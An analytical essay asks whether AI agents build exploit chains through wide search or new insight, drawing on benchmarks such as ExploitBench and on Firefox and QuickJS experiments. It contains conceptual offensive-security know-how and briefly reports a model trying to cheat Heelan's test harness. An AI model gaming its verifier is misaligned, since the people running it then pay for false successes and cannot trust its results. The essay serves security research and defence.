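# Wide search or new insight in exploit chains found by AI

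## What an exploit chain is and what could be new about one

An exploit chain is a series of software flaws that an attacker uses in order, each making the next one usable, to achieve something that no single flaw would allow. Building one has long been slow work for specialists, but AI agents now do it too. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview, a language model from the company Anthropic, had written a web browser exploit that linked four flaws. It had also written nearly a dozen exploits that each linked two to four flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The model wrote some of its exploits in hours, while expert testers said they would have needed weeks.

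How agents manage this is in dispute. They may be trying a great many combinations of known techniques, faster and more patiently than people do. Or they may be having new ideas about how to attack software.

The difference between wide search and new insight matters most directly because it affects how much an attacker gains by spending more money. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times over the code of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw, which was 27 years old, cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. If chains come from repeated attempts like these, an attacker with a bigger budget gets more of them, and a weaker model may catch up with a stronger one if enough is spent on running it. Spending more on the weaker model helps little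 if chains depend on ideas that it never produces.

The answer also bears on whether software flaws will run out. Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that a single Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified with an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called such defects "finite" and said that defenders can at last find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. That hope is most plausible if attackers draw on a fixed set of known kinds of flaw. A new kind can make code vulnerable that everyone had thought sound, and defenders would then have to search it again. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, rejects the hope on other grounds, arguing that no specification captures everything people want from a program and that modern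 programs are parts of larger systems that no single organisation can see whole.

Carlini and colleagues expect defences to weaken if they only make an attack tedious, because a model run at large scale can get through the tedious steps quickly. They have more confidence in hard barriers. But one new idea might still defeat a barrier that stops every known technique, however often an attacker tries them.

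### The parts of a chain

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw to do this. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* makes the distinction precise. It treats every program as an imitation of an ideal machine that the programmer had in mind, with a set of states and rules for moving between them. A flaw lets an attacker push the real computer into a "weird state", which corresponds to nothing in the ideal machine. The program keeps running and applies its rules to a state they were never written for, so each further input acts as an instruction to a computer that nobody meant to build. An exploit is a program for that unintended computer, and it succeeds when it breaks a security property of the ideal machine.

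Dullien's worked example is a small server that stores secrets under 32-bit passwords. The server is secure if an attacker who sends n messages has at most an n/2³² chance of obtaining someone else's secret, which is what guessing would achieve. Dullien wrote two versions of the server and let the attacker flip one bit of main memory at any moment. In the version that stores secrets in a linked list, where each entry holds the location of the next, one flip is enough to extract a secret. For the version that uses a plain array, Dullien proved that the flip gives no significant advantage, because an attacker without it could get the same results with at most 10,000 extra messages. Whether a memory corruption is exploitable can therefore depend on how the program stores its data. An exploitable vulnerability probably has infinitely many exploits.

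An imaginary chain against a phone might start with a browser flaw that lets a web page run the attacker's code, but only inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions. A second flaw reveals where the operating system keeps its data in memory. A third flaw, in the operating system, then lets the attacker alter that data and escape the sandbox. Each capability the attacker gains, such as reading protected memory, is a primitive that can be reused in later steps.

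The chain includes the leak of memory locations because operating systems randomise where their code and data sit in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know what the write will hit. This randomisation is a mitigation, a defence meant to make a vulnerability hard to exploit even while it remains unfixed. Carlini and colleagues say this is why attackers chain vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, since a single vulnerability often permits only a forbidden read or a forbidden write, and neither is much use alone.

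Trail of Bits' *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird* (2018) traces the contest between attackers and vendors back to the Morris worm of 1988. Attackers rely on certain primitives, vendors introduce mitigations that break them, and the cycle repeats. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of the previous year's attacks, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) found several chains against phones that used three or more vulnerabilities. Other attackers used a single flaw because they settled for access to one application. The length of a chain therefore mostly reflects how many barriers stood between the attacker and the goal, and is a poor measure of ingenuity.

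A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, and an N-day is one that someone has already disclosed or patched. Charrier and colleagues define zero-days more narrowly, as flaws that attackers exploited before a public patch existed, and counted 90 of those in 2025. Google (2023) described Android N-days that left users as exposed as zero-days would, because phone manufacturers had not yet passed on the original vendor's patch.

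### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them are separate skills, and AI models did not acquire them together. Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, found vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way in 29 other attempts. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview also found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences prevented it from exploiting any of them.

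A proof of concept lies between the two. It is an input that triggers a flaw, which shows that the flaw is real. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, note that earlier benchmarks typically stopped at this stage. The newer ExploitBench grades a range of capabilities, from triggering a flaw up to running arbitrary code.

Experts are bad at judging by inspection which flaws can be exploited. Dullien lists several memory errors that much of the security community thought useless to attackers until someone exploited them. Carlini and colleagues were similarly surprised by a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. They might have concluded from the source code that a standard mitigation made it harmless, and only the model's working exploit showed that the mitigation did not apply.

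Attackers have exploited just 1% of the vulnerabilities discovered by AI, according to research by the security firm VulnCheck (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). This is a reason to be less alarmed by raw counts of flaws, but it does not show that the other 99% are unexploitable. Attackers may have had easier options, or the flaws may have been patched first.

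### Agents, harnesses, verifiers and budgets

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers and finds that researchers use the word "agent" inconsistently. At its core, an agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It observes the current state, chooses an action such as running a program, and uses the result to choose the next one. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits.

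Carlini and colleagues used a simple harness. They put the target program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, they first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. They then assigned separate copies of the model to separate files, starting with the highest rated, and had a final copy filter out trivial reports. The researchers thus set part of the search strategy themselves by deciding how to divide the work. Within each run, though, the model's search was more directed than blind trial and error, because it read the code, formed a hypothesis about what might be wrong and tested it.

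A verifier is an automatic test of whether an attempt succeeded. For memory errors, a tool called AddressSanitizer detects illegal memory accesses as they happen. All 112 bugs that Anthropic reported to Firefox after testing Opus 4.6 were real. AddressSanitizer does not detect logic flaws, where the code performs no illegal operation but does something its designers did not intend. Verifying an exploit requires a different kind of test. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 patched vulnerabilities described by Cheng and colleagues, the agent must retrieve a freshly generated secret that only a successful attack can reach.

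The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write on a task, counted in word fragments called tokens, and it serves as a measure of the computing used. Benchmarks also set cruder limits, such as 300 turns of the loop in ExploitBench and two hours in ExploitGym. A larger budget can allow longer attempts or more of them. Researchers describe the gain from repetition with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. A reliable verifier makes repetition worthwhile because it finds one success among a thousand failures without anyone having to read them.

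### Four levels of novelty

People who call a chain "new" can mean quite different things by it. Four levels are worth keeping apart, from the most ordinary upwards:

1. A new instance of a known bug class, that is, of a recognised family of flaws that share a cause. A programmer forgets to check the length of an incoming message, as thousands have before, in a program where nobody had noticed.
2. A new combination of known techniques. An attacker joins a familiar kind of information leak to a familiar kind of memory overwrite, in a pairing that nobody had tried on that product.
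3. A new technique. An attacker works out an unfamiliar way of turning a familiar flaw into control, and others can reuse it.
4. A new bug class, or a general break of a mitigation. Researchers learn that repeated access to some memory cells can flip bits in their neighbours, the hardware fault known as Rowhammer, and programs with no mistake in their code become open to attack.

Parts of the same attack can belong to different levels. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) describes FORCEDENTRY, an attack on Apple's iMessage. It started from a classic integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. The bug was not novel, but two of Stone's colleagues at Google called the exploit built on it one of the most technically sophisticated they had ever seen.

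A chain that contains a newly found zero-day is new by definition, but the ideas in it may not be. Stone examined all 58 zero-days that defenders caught in use during 2021 and judged only two of them novel, both from FORCEDENTRY. Thirty-nine of the 58 were memory corruption flaws, mostly from well-known classes. Stone (2022) later found that at least nine of 18 zero-days from the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. These counts cover human attackers, and only attacks that someone detected and disclosed, so the most original work may be missing. Even so, old ideas were clearly enough to break into well-defended products. Charrier and colleagues still saw mostly familiar types of flaw in 2025, although some spyware vendors had found novel ways past recent security boundaries.

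Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on zero-days because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported. But the model may still have learned the bug class and the exploitation technique from its training text and applied both to new code, much as a competent human researcher would.

### Boden's distinctions

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004) clears up a similar confusion about human ideas. She defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable, and separates two senses of "new". An idea may be new to the person who has it, or new in history, meaning that as far as anyone knows, nobody had it before. A girl who has never read *Macbeth* and likens sleep to knitting up a ravelled sleeve is being creative, even though Shakespeare had the idea first.

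Boden then distinguishes three ways of reaching a new idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, and the result has value only if the ideas are linked in some intelligible way. Exploratory creativity finds ideas that an established style of thinking already allows. Transformational creativity changes the style itself, making possible ideas that it previously ruled out. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) recasts these as search operations for language models. Combination changes the source from which a solution takes its structure, exploration changes the candidate solution under fixed rules, and transformation changes the rules about what may count as a solution. Boden (2009) holds in *Computer Models of Creativity* that AI can model all three kinds of creativity.

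This scheme fits exploits better than art in one respect, because the value of an exploit is easier to judge. Boden thought judging value was the hard part for a creative program, since people can rarely state their aesthetic standards precisely. With exploits, a verifier can check whether each one works.

A new instance of a known bug class is exploratory, because it is a spot on the map that nobody had visited. A new combination of techniques is combinational. A new bug class or a general break of a mitigation is the best candidate for transformation, since it changes what defenders and attackers think possible. A new technique is harder to classify. Boden compares it to building a new road, which changes the map, but on Dullien's account every exploit for a given flaw is already a possible program for the accidental computer, so even an astonishing technique was on the map from the start.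 Boden treats transformation as the deepest kind of creativity, but that ranking does not carry over cleanly to exploits, because a combination of known techniques can be more surprising than a minor new technique.

The distinction between exploring and transforming is not sharp. The computer scientist Alan Bundy illustrated this with rugby in the comments on Boden's essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010). A team that finds a new tactic explores the game, and a board that rewrites the rules transforms it, but the board is also exploring a space of possible rules. Boden agreed. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) concludes that one can distinguish transformation from well-prepared exploration only by fixing the point at which exploration begins.

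"New to the maker" is also hard to apply to a language model, because outsiders seldom know everything in its training text. Cheng and colleagues report that in ExploitBench, Mythos Preview wrote a near-deterministic exploit for a known flaw, where the public exploits had depended on chance. Seunghyun Lee, who co-created the benchmark, knew of no public information on the technique, but had once discussed the same plan privately with another researcher, and they had dropped it as too complex. In Boden's terms, the idea was probably new to the model and certainly not new in history. A more practical starting point for judging an AI-built exploit is the public record as of the model's training cutoff, because the model is unlikely to have simply remembered a technique missing from that record, even if people had discussed it privately.

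## The view that agents succeed by searching more widely

People who hold this view claim that AI agents find most exploits by working through a great many possibilities, not blindly but with techniques that others have already written down. Few people had the skill for this and fewer had the patience, and agents now provide both for the price of computing. Breunig (2026) puts the view bluntly in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*: "You don't get points for being clever. You win by paying more." In proof of work, which some cryptocurrencies use, computers compete by guessing until a guess passes a test, and the owner of the most computing power wins most often. Breunig concludes that defenders must spend more tokens finding the flaws in their systems than attackers will spend exploiting them.

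### Heelan's QuickJS experiment

The most carefully documented evidence for this view is an experiment in Heelan's (2026) *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. An agent built on Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 had found a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The flaw was new, so the models could not have memorised a public exploit for it. Heelan then asked agents built on Opus 4.5 and on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to exploit it in six scenarios. The scenarios differed in which mitigations were switched on, what the agent could assume about the state of memory, and the goal, such as opening a command shell or connecting to an outside server.

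Heelan allowed ten runs per agent and 30 million tokens per run, which came to about $30 with Opus 4.5. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, mostly in under an hour. Both models first turned the flaw into a primitive for reading and changing the program's memory at will. To do this, they read the source code, ran the program in a debugger, and used trial and error.

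In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write specified text to a specified file. Heelan had removed QuickJS's file-handling functions and turned on a full set of defences: randomised memory locations, a ban on running data as code, two checks on the order in which the program's instructions may run, and a sandbox that stopped it from launching a shell. GPT-5.2 got past all of them with a chain of seven function calls. The successful run took just over three hours, used 50 million tokens and cost about $50. Heelan was running four agents in parallel, so the total cost was closer to $150. The usual limit of 30 million tokens was too low for this task, and Starlog's write-up of the published code puts the budgets at between 30 and 60 million.

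These exploits relied on known weaknesses in the mitigations and on gaps in how real systems apply them. None broke a mitigation in general, and Heelan does not present them as breakthroughs. Human exploit developers use the same gaps, and they do not usually invent a new break for each exploit either. Heelan points out that the chains as a whole were new by definition, because they started from a previously unknown flaw. Most of them therefore belong at the second level of novelty, as new combinations of known techniques.

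The solution to the hardest task may have been a new technique. Heelan had not seen the approach before and could find no example of it online, but suspects that professional exploit developers or players in hacking contests know it and have never written it down. One person's check of the public record is not enough to decide whether it was new. GPT-5.2 found the approach through a long search, as one would expect on the search view, but its possible novelty makes it awkward evidence for that view.

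QuickJS is also an easy target. Heelan estimates that it has a tenth of the code of the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times less complex. The security firm Calif found a similar gap between whole browsers. *MAD Bugs*, its series on flaws found with AI, describes how the team took control of the page-rendering part of Ladybird, a young browser with few defences, within hours. Calif estimates that a specialist team would need months to do the same in Chrome, and would still be confined to a sandbox. Chrome has added layers of defence over eighteen years, each in response to an earlier generation of attacks.

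AI models have since exploited harder targets. Within months of Heelan's post, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits against Firefox's JavaScript engine. In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and written 948 working exploits that raise an attacker's privileges, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Heelan was right to expect success beyond a small interpreter. But these results came from newer and better models, so they do not show that Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have achieved the same with a larger budget.

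### Tokens in place of hackers

Heelan calls a task industrialised once the number of tokens an organisation can use on it limits how much gets done, and thinks exploit development is close to that point. Heelan advises planning for a near future in which a state or criminal group is limited by its token throughput (the tokens it can process over time) and no longer by how many hackers it employs. Part of the reason is that preparing unnecessarily would do less harm than being caught unprepared.

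For a wide search to succeed, the agent must be able to look for solutions without human help, which requires a place to experiment, suitable tools and a model that makes sensible decisions. It also needs a fast, accurate and automatic way to verify those solutions. Exploits are unusually easy to verify this way because an exploit by definition makes something happen that should be impossible. QuickJS, for instance, cannot normally open a network connection or start another program, so Heelan's harness counted an exploit as successful if it received a connection from a newly started shell.

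Even so, Heelan caught one of the models trying to cheat, as the German technology site heise noted in *AI and Security*. Cheating matters more as the search gets wider, because among thousands of attempts, some are likely to pass a slightly faulty test without doing the job. The person running the search then pays for false successes.

Heelan's main evidence that tokens are the limit is that larger token budgets kept producing solutions as the tasks became harder. Heelan ran out of money before the models stopped making progress. OpenAI had described the same pattern in Aardvark, its project for finding vulnerabilities, which found more and better bugs when it used more tokens. Breunig relies on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which models also kept progressing as their budgets grew.

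The argument does not extend to every part of an attack. An agent can develop an exploit offline, failing as often as it likes, and use only the version that works. But when it moves through a victim's network, part of the search has to happen there, and a single wrong action can alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan says the QuickJS results reveal little about such tasks, which are not a matter of using more tokens to cover more of a search space.

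The institute's tests do include a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and Breunig puts the cost of each attempt at $12,500. By July 2026, the best publicly released models were completing it in six or seven of ten attempts, according to *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026). These results show that agents can carry out long attacks, but Heelan's exception still applies. Mythos Preview's seven failures had no consequence beyond the money spent, but on a real network the first failure might have exposed the attacker.

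Heelan suggests watching whether companies start selling agents that use general-purpose models to do the work of engineers who keep large computer systems running. Like intruders, these engineers can make a single mistake that cannot be undone, such as deleting the live database. If such agents go on sale, the same models can probably do much of an intruder's work.

### Ptacek's jigsaw puzzles

Heelan's argument is about what agents can do with a flaw once they have it. Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, offers a broader explanation of why agents suit vulnerability research as a whole. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (Ptacek, 2026) argues that researchers find vulnerabilities by matching code against known bug classes, then working out whether an attacker can reach and exploit the flaw. Language models have already absorbed every documented bug class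 and enormous amounts of source code. The remaining work is an "implicit search problem", in which nobody has listed the possible answers but each attempt clearly succeeds or fails. An agent can keep searching indefinitely without getting bored.

Ptacek says that expert researchers have spent perhaps 20% of their time on computer science and the other 80% on huge jigsaw puzzles. For some years, the best exploit developers had to know how programs lay out fonts in memory, only because font code is complicated and handles data that an attacker can supply. Much ordinary software has stayed safe because the few people able to learn such details preferred to attack browsers, which pay better. Ptacek expects that protection to disappear, leaving routers, printers and hospital equipment exposed.

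The main evidence is a search Carlini ran with Opus 4.6, a simpler forerunner of his file-by-file search with Mythos Preview. He repeated the same request for every file in a project, changing only where the model should start, and almost all the reports that passed a second check were real. Anthropic's team found 500 serious vulnerabilities with that model. Ptacek compares the runs to pulls on a slot machine. Because a model's output is partly random, each run can go differently, and changing the starting file stops the runs from all settling on the same obvious places.

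Exploit chains also fit this view. About a dozen years ago, attackers could take over websites built with Ruby on Rails, a popular web framework, by combining three obscure but not secret facts about how it handled incoming data. Ptacek argues that a model trained on the world's open-source web code already contains all the facts of this kind, so someone only has to ask it whether an anonymous visitor could take control. On this view, several layers of sandboxing present an agent with the same problem several times.

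Willison (2026), in a short post of the same title, sums up these reasons as knowledge built into the model, pattern matching and brute force. Only brute force grows with the attacker's budget. The other two come with the model, and a better model may have more of both. Ptacek's appeal to the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 observation that AI methods relying on more data and computing have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise, likewise supports both wider search and better models. It favors simple scripts over elaborate security tools, but much of the computing Sutton had in mind goes into training a model, and running an existing model for longer does not add to its training.

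The sharpest objection in the essay comes from someone Ptacek calls the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows. This researcher agrees that agents will produce working zero-days in practically everything, but regards these as variations on well-documented themes. The researcher argues that many techniques have never been documented and that agents may not be able to rediscover them. Ptacek accepts that this could leave room for people at the very top of the field, but replies that most exploit development is not new science and that the most consequential findings of his own career tended to be boring.

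### Mozilla's 271 fixes

The largest body of practical evidence that AI finds familiar kinds of flaw comes from Firefox. Drawing on Mozilla's years of experience with elite security researchers, Bobby Holley judged Mythos Preview just as capable. Holley reported that the model could find every category and complexity of flaw that people can, but had found none that an elite researcher could not have found. Holley thinks this will last because people designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could reason about whether each was correct, which should keep its flaws limited in number and within human understanding.

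This matters for defence because attackers have always benefited from flaws that people could find and automatic tools could not. An attacker could spend months of expert labour on a single bug, while Mozilla had to guard against all of them. If machines can find everything a person can, both sides can find flaws with little effort and the attackers' advantage shrinks. Holley warns that if AI comes to write more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to follow, and flaws might multiply faster than anyone can find them.

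Holley's evidence supports only part of the search view. It suggests that the flaws were not of a new kind, but he does not credit brute force with finding them. He says that the model reasons through source code as human experts do, and contrasts it with fuzzing, the automatic testing of programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. The claim that an expert could have found every bug also relies partly on hindsight, because a flaw is much easier to understand once someone has pointed it out. Of the flaws Mozilla later described, one was 20 years old and another was 15, yet no expert had reported either.

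The count of 271 was also disputed. Mozilla's security advisory for the release credited Claude, Anthropic's family of models, with only three CVEs, the numbered entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* inferred that many of the flaws were probably minor. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers* (2026) argued that the public record supported only three vulnerabilities. Anthropic's 112 earlier reports from Opus 4.6 had led to 22 CVEs, about five reports per CVE. The new figures implied about 90 per CVE, so Mozilla appeared to have changed what it was counting. The article added that nearly all the credited flaws were memory errors in areas that fuzzers had tested for a decade, and that none was a sandbox escape.

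Mozilla answered most of this in May, in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mozilla gives a separate CVE to each flaw that outsiders report, but it had been grouping the flaws its own staff found. Three grouped entries in the release covered 316 bugs, including the 271 that Mozilla's staff had found with Mythos Preview. The three CVEs credited to Claude came from earlier reports by Anthropic and were not part of the 271. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It also published a sample of the bugs, several of which were sandbox escapes.

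Most of the flaws were serious by Mozilla's usual standard, but that standard does not require a working exploit. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity when it causes certain kinds of memory error and ordinary browsing could trigger it. It assumes that any such bug might be exploitable with enough effort and generally does not check whether it is. One such bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox. The 271 fixes are therefore good evidence about finding flaws but much weaker evidence about building exploit chains.

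It is still unclear whether the flaws are running out. Mozilla said in May that it had not yet reached the end of them. According to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026), Firefox 159 shipped in October with 167 security fixes, and GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws. The Taipei reporter 何 (2026) writes in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that security fixes take up 27% of Firefox engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier.

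The fall from 271 to 167 may not show progress, because the two numbers are hard to compare. Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September, which leaves less time for fixes to pile up between versions. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, also report that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory flaw its staff find, and they warn against using CVE counts alone to measure security. A better test of Holley's claim would be to search the same old code repeatedly with successive models and see whether the number of new flaws found falls towards zero. Any program of limited length has a limited number of defects, so the claim is interesting only if defenders can find them faster than developers add more.

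### How much judgement the search needs

Heelan concedes that spending more tokens covers more of the search space only if the model has some baseline ability to take in information, react to it and choose a sensible next step. Suppose GPT-5.2, in the hardest QuickJS task, had needed to pick seven function calls in the right order from just a thousand candidates. There would be 1,000⁷, or 10²¹, possible sequences. Even at one token per sequence, 50 million tokens would have covered only one in 20 trillion, so the model must have used that baseline ability to rule out nearly all the sequences without trying them.

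Repeated runs have a similar limit. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds once in a thousand runs has a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts, and a 95% chance in three thousand. If it succeeds once in a million runs, a thousand attempts give it only a 0.1% chance. If it can never succeed, more attempts don't help. These figures overstate the benefit of repetition because runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Starting runs from different files, as Carlini does, helps by making them less alike.

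The programmer antirez uses this limit to argue against the comparison with proof of work. In a cryptocurrency, enough guessing will eventually produce an answer, but a model can take only so many meaningfully different paths through a piece of code. Once repeated runs have covered those paths, further runs add nothing, and what the model can find is limited by its intelligence.

Heelan claims that current models have enough judgement for exploit development, so how much they achieve now depends on the token budget. This objection is weaker against Heelan than against Breunig, because Heelan never claimed that tokens could replace judgement altogether. Heelan's claim could be true for QuickJS but not for Chrome. The disagreement is about whether models need only a certain level of judgement, beyond which results depend on how many tokens are spent, or need more judgement for each harder target.

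### What should happen if the view is right

If wide search explains agents' success, a fixed model should keep finding new exploits as its budget grows, with gains that shrink only slowly. A weaker model that has passed the threshold should be able to match a stronger one by making more attempts, at least on targets where both have some chance. The view becomes doubtful if the weaker model levels off and the stronger one then succeeds within a few runs.

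If this view is right, experts who analyze the exploits should mostly find new instances of known bug classes or new combinations of known techniques. An occasional technique may look new but turn out to be common knowledge among professionals. If agents regularly used techniques that specialists had never seen, that would be hard to explain by search through documented methods. A new bug class or a general break of a mitigation would be even harder to explain.

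Agents should also do best where their failed attempts go unnoticed and they can check their results automatically. Their lead over people should be smaller on live networks, where defenders may notice failed attempts, and when searching for logic flaws, where it is hard to write a test for success.

On this view, hard barriers should outlast defences that are merely tedious to get past, as Carlini and colleagues expect. nebelwelt's *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* reports that the tedious ones are already failing, because agents can improve an exploit bit by bit until it works. A hard barrier held in Firefox. Researchers had escaped its sandbox several times by tampering with objects that its privileged code relied on, so Mozilla made those objects unchangeable. Mozilla later saw in its logs that the models had tried that route many times and failed.

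## The view that stronger models have insight that wider search lacks

On this view, some steps in an exploit depend on an idea, and a model that never comes up with the idea will not succeed by trying again. The idea need not be new, but no documented recipe contains it. If the view is right, weaker models should get stuck at the same difficult steps however many attempts they make, and a stronger model should pass them within a few attempts. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) compared nine models on 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and found something close to this pattern.

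### How ExploitBench measures progress

V8 is unusually hard to exploit. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who exploits one of these flaws in the deployed version of V8, even though the flaw is already public. Part of the difficulty is that V8 has its own sandbox inside the browser's. V8's sandbox isolates the memory that holds a web page's objects, so an attacker who corrupts that memory still cannot reach the rest of the process.

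Lee and Brumley left V8's usual defences on. They gave each model the source code, debugging tools, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no working exploit. The patch shows which lines were wrong, so the benchmark measures how well models exploit flaws and hardly tests whether they can find them.

The score covers 16 capabilities in five tiers. Two capabilities show that an input reaches the patched code, and three show that it triggers the flaw, such as by crashing the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. Four work only inside V8's sandbox, such as reading and changing the memory there. Five reach outside the sandbox, by revealing where parts of the process are in memory or by reading and changing memory anywhere in the process. The top two are redirecting the program to a chosen location and running code the attacker chooses.

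Software does all the grading. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the grader puts a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. It runs the test three times, with a new number and a different memory layout each time, and gives credit only if all three succeed, so an old exploit copied word for word has little chance of passing. The models submitted 429 attempts that relied on a fixed memory address, and none earned credit.

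Each run lasted at most 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Every model got three runs at each flaw, and Lee and Brumley credited it with a capability if it showed that capability in any of the three.

### Where the models stopped

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws, while the eight publicly available models achieved it on none. The table shows on how many flaws each model reached each stage in the main arm of the experiment, where models worked without coaching.

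| Model | Triggered the flaw | Primitive inside the sandbox | Primitive beyond the sandbox | Code execution | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
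| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 (MiniMax) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.77 |
| Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

Four of the public models rarely got further than triggering a flaw. The other four often built primitives inside V8's sandbox but almost never escaped it. Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview met no such boundary, but they say this only of the 21 flaws where it escaped. The sandbox also stopped Mythos Preview on at least 14 of the 35 flaws where it built a primitive inside, so the models differ greatly, but still in degree.

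Public models did best on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact format for fast code on web pages, where the engine mistakes one type of data for another. Lee and Brumley explain that the route from such a flaw to a primitive inside the sandbox is short and documented. Flaws in the compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code while the page runs, require a model to work out when each of several optimisation stages happens and how they affect one another. The public models built no primitives from those flaws. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on three of them, as well as on six WebAssembly flaws and nine from an older, mixed group. Three successes are few, but they are the part of the results that most suggests stronger models have insight, because the weaker models failed where they had no documented route to follow.

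According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, many older benchmarks hid much of this gap because GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored close to the maximum.

Two accounts of the experiment disagree with the paper. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic had no involvement in the measurements, but Cheng and colleagues say that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. This is less of a concern because the grading was automatic. More importantly, Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, announced that GPT-5.5 had got past the sandbox for about half the flaws and achieved code execution on two. In the paper, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox on 20 of the 41 flaws when it used Codex, OpenAI's own harness, but got outside on only one. Bugcrowd may have confused the two tiers. If it did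 not, the sandbox was a much weaker barrier to public models than the paper suggests.

### What the unused turns mean

Lee and Brumley conclude that the public models were limited by their reasoning rather than by the number of turns they were allowed. The failed runs stopped progressing with widely varying numbers of turns left. If the models had only needed more turns, most of the failed runs should have used all 300. Mythos Preview's success under the same limit also shows that 300 turns can be enough.

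But a model can stop for reasons other than a lack of ideas. Every model had instructions not to give up, and some stopped early anyway. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behavior on a larger set of flaws, where Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often quit after deciding that a flaw was unexploitable. Opus 4.7 exploited only seven flaws, compared with 15 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and the average Opus 4.7 run cost about a sixth as much. The newer model probably exploited fewer because it gave up sooner, not because it had fewer ideas.

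A second arm of ExploitBench partly addresses this objection. Its harness automatically prompted models to continue if they stopped early, to submit what they had after 50 turns without a submission, and to consolidate their progress after using three-quarters of their turns. GPT-5.5 then built primitives inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, and Kimi K2.6 did so on three, up from none, so some of the turns they had left unused would have been useful. Still, no public model achieved code execution. Opus 4.7 got outside the sandbox on one flaw, up from none, and GPT-5.5 did so on one, down from two.

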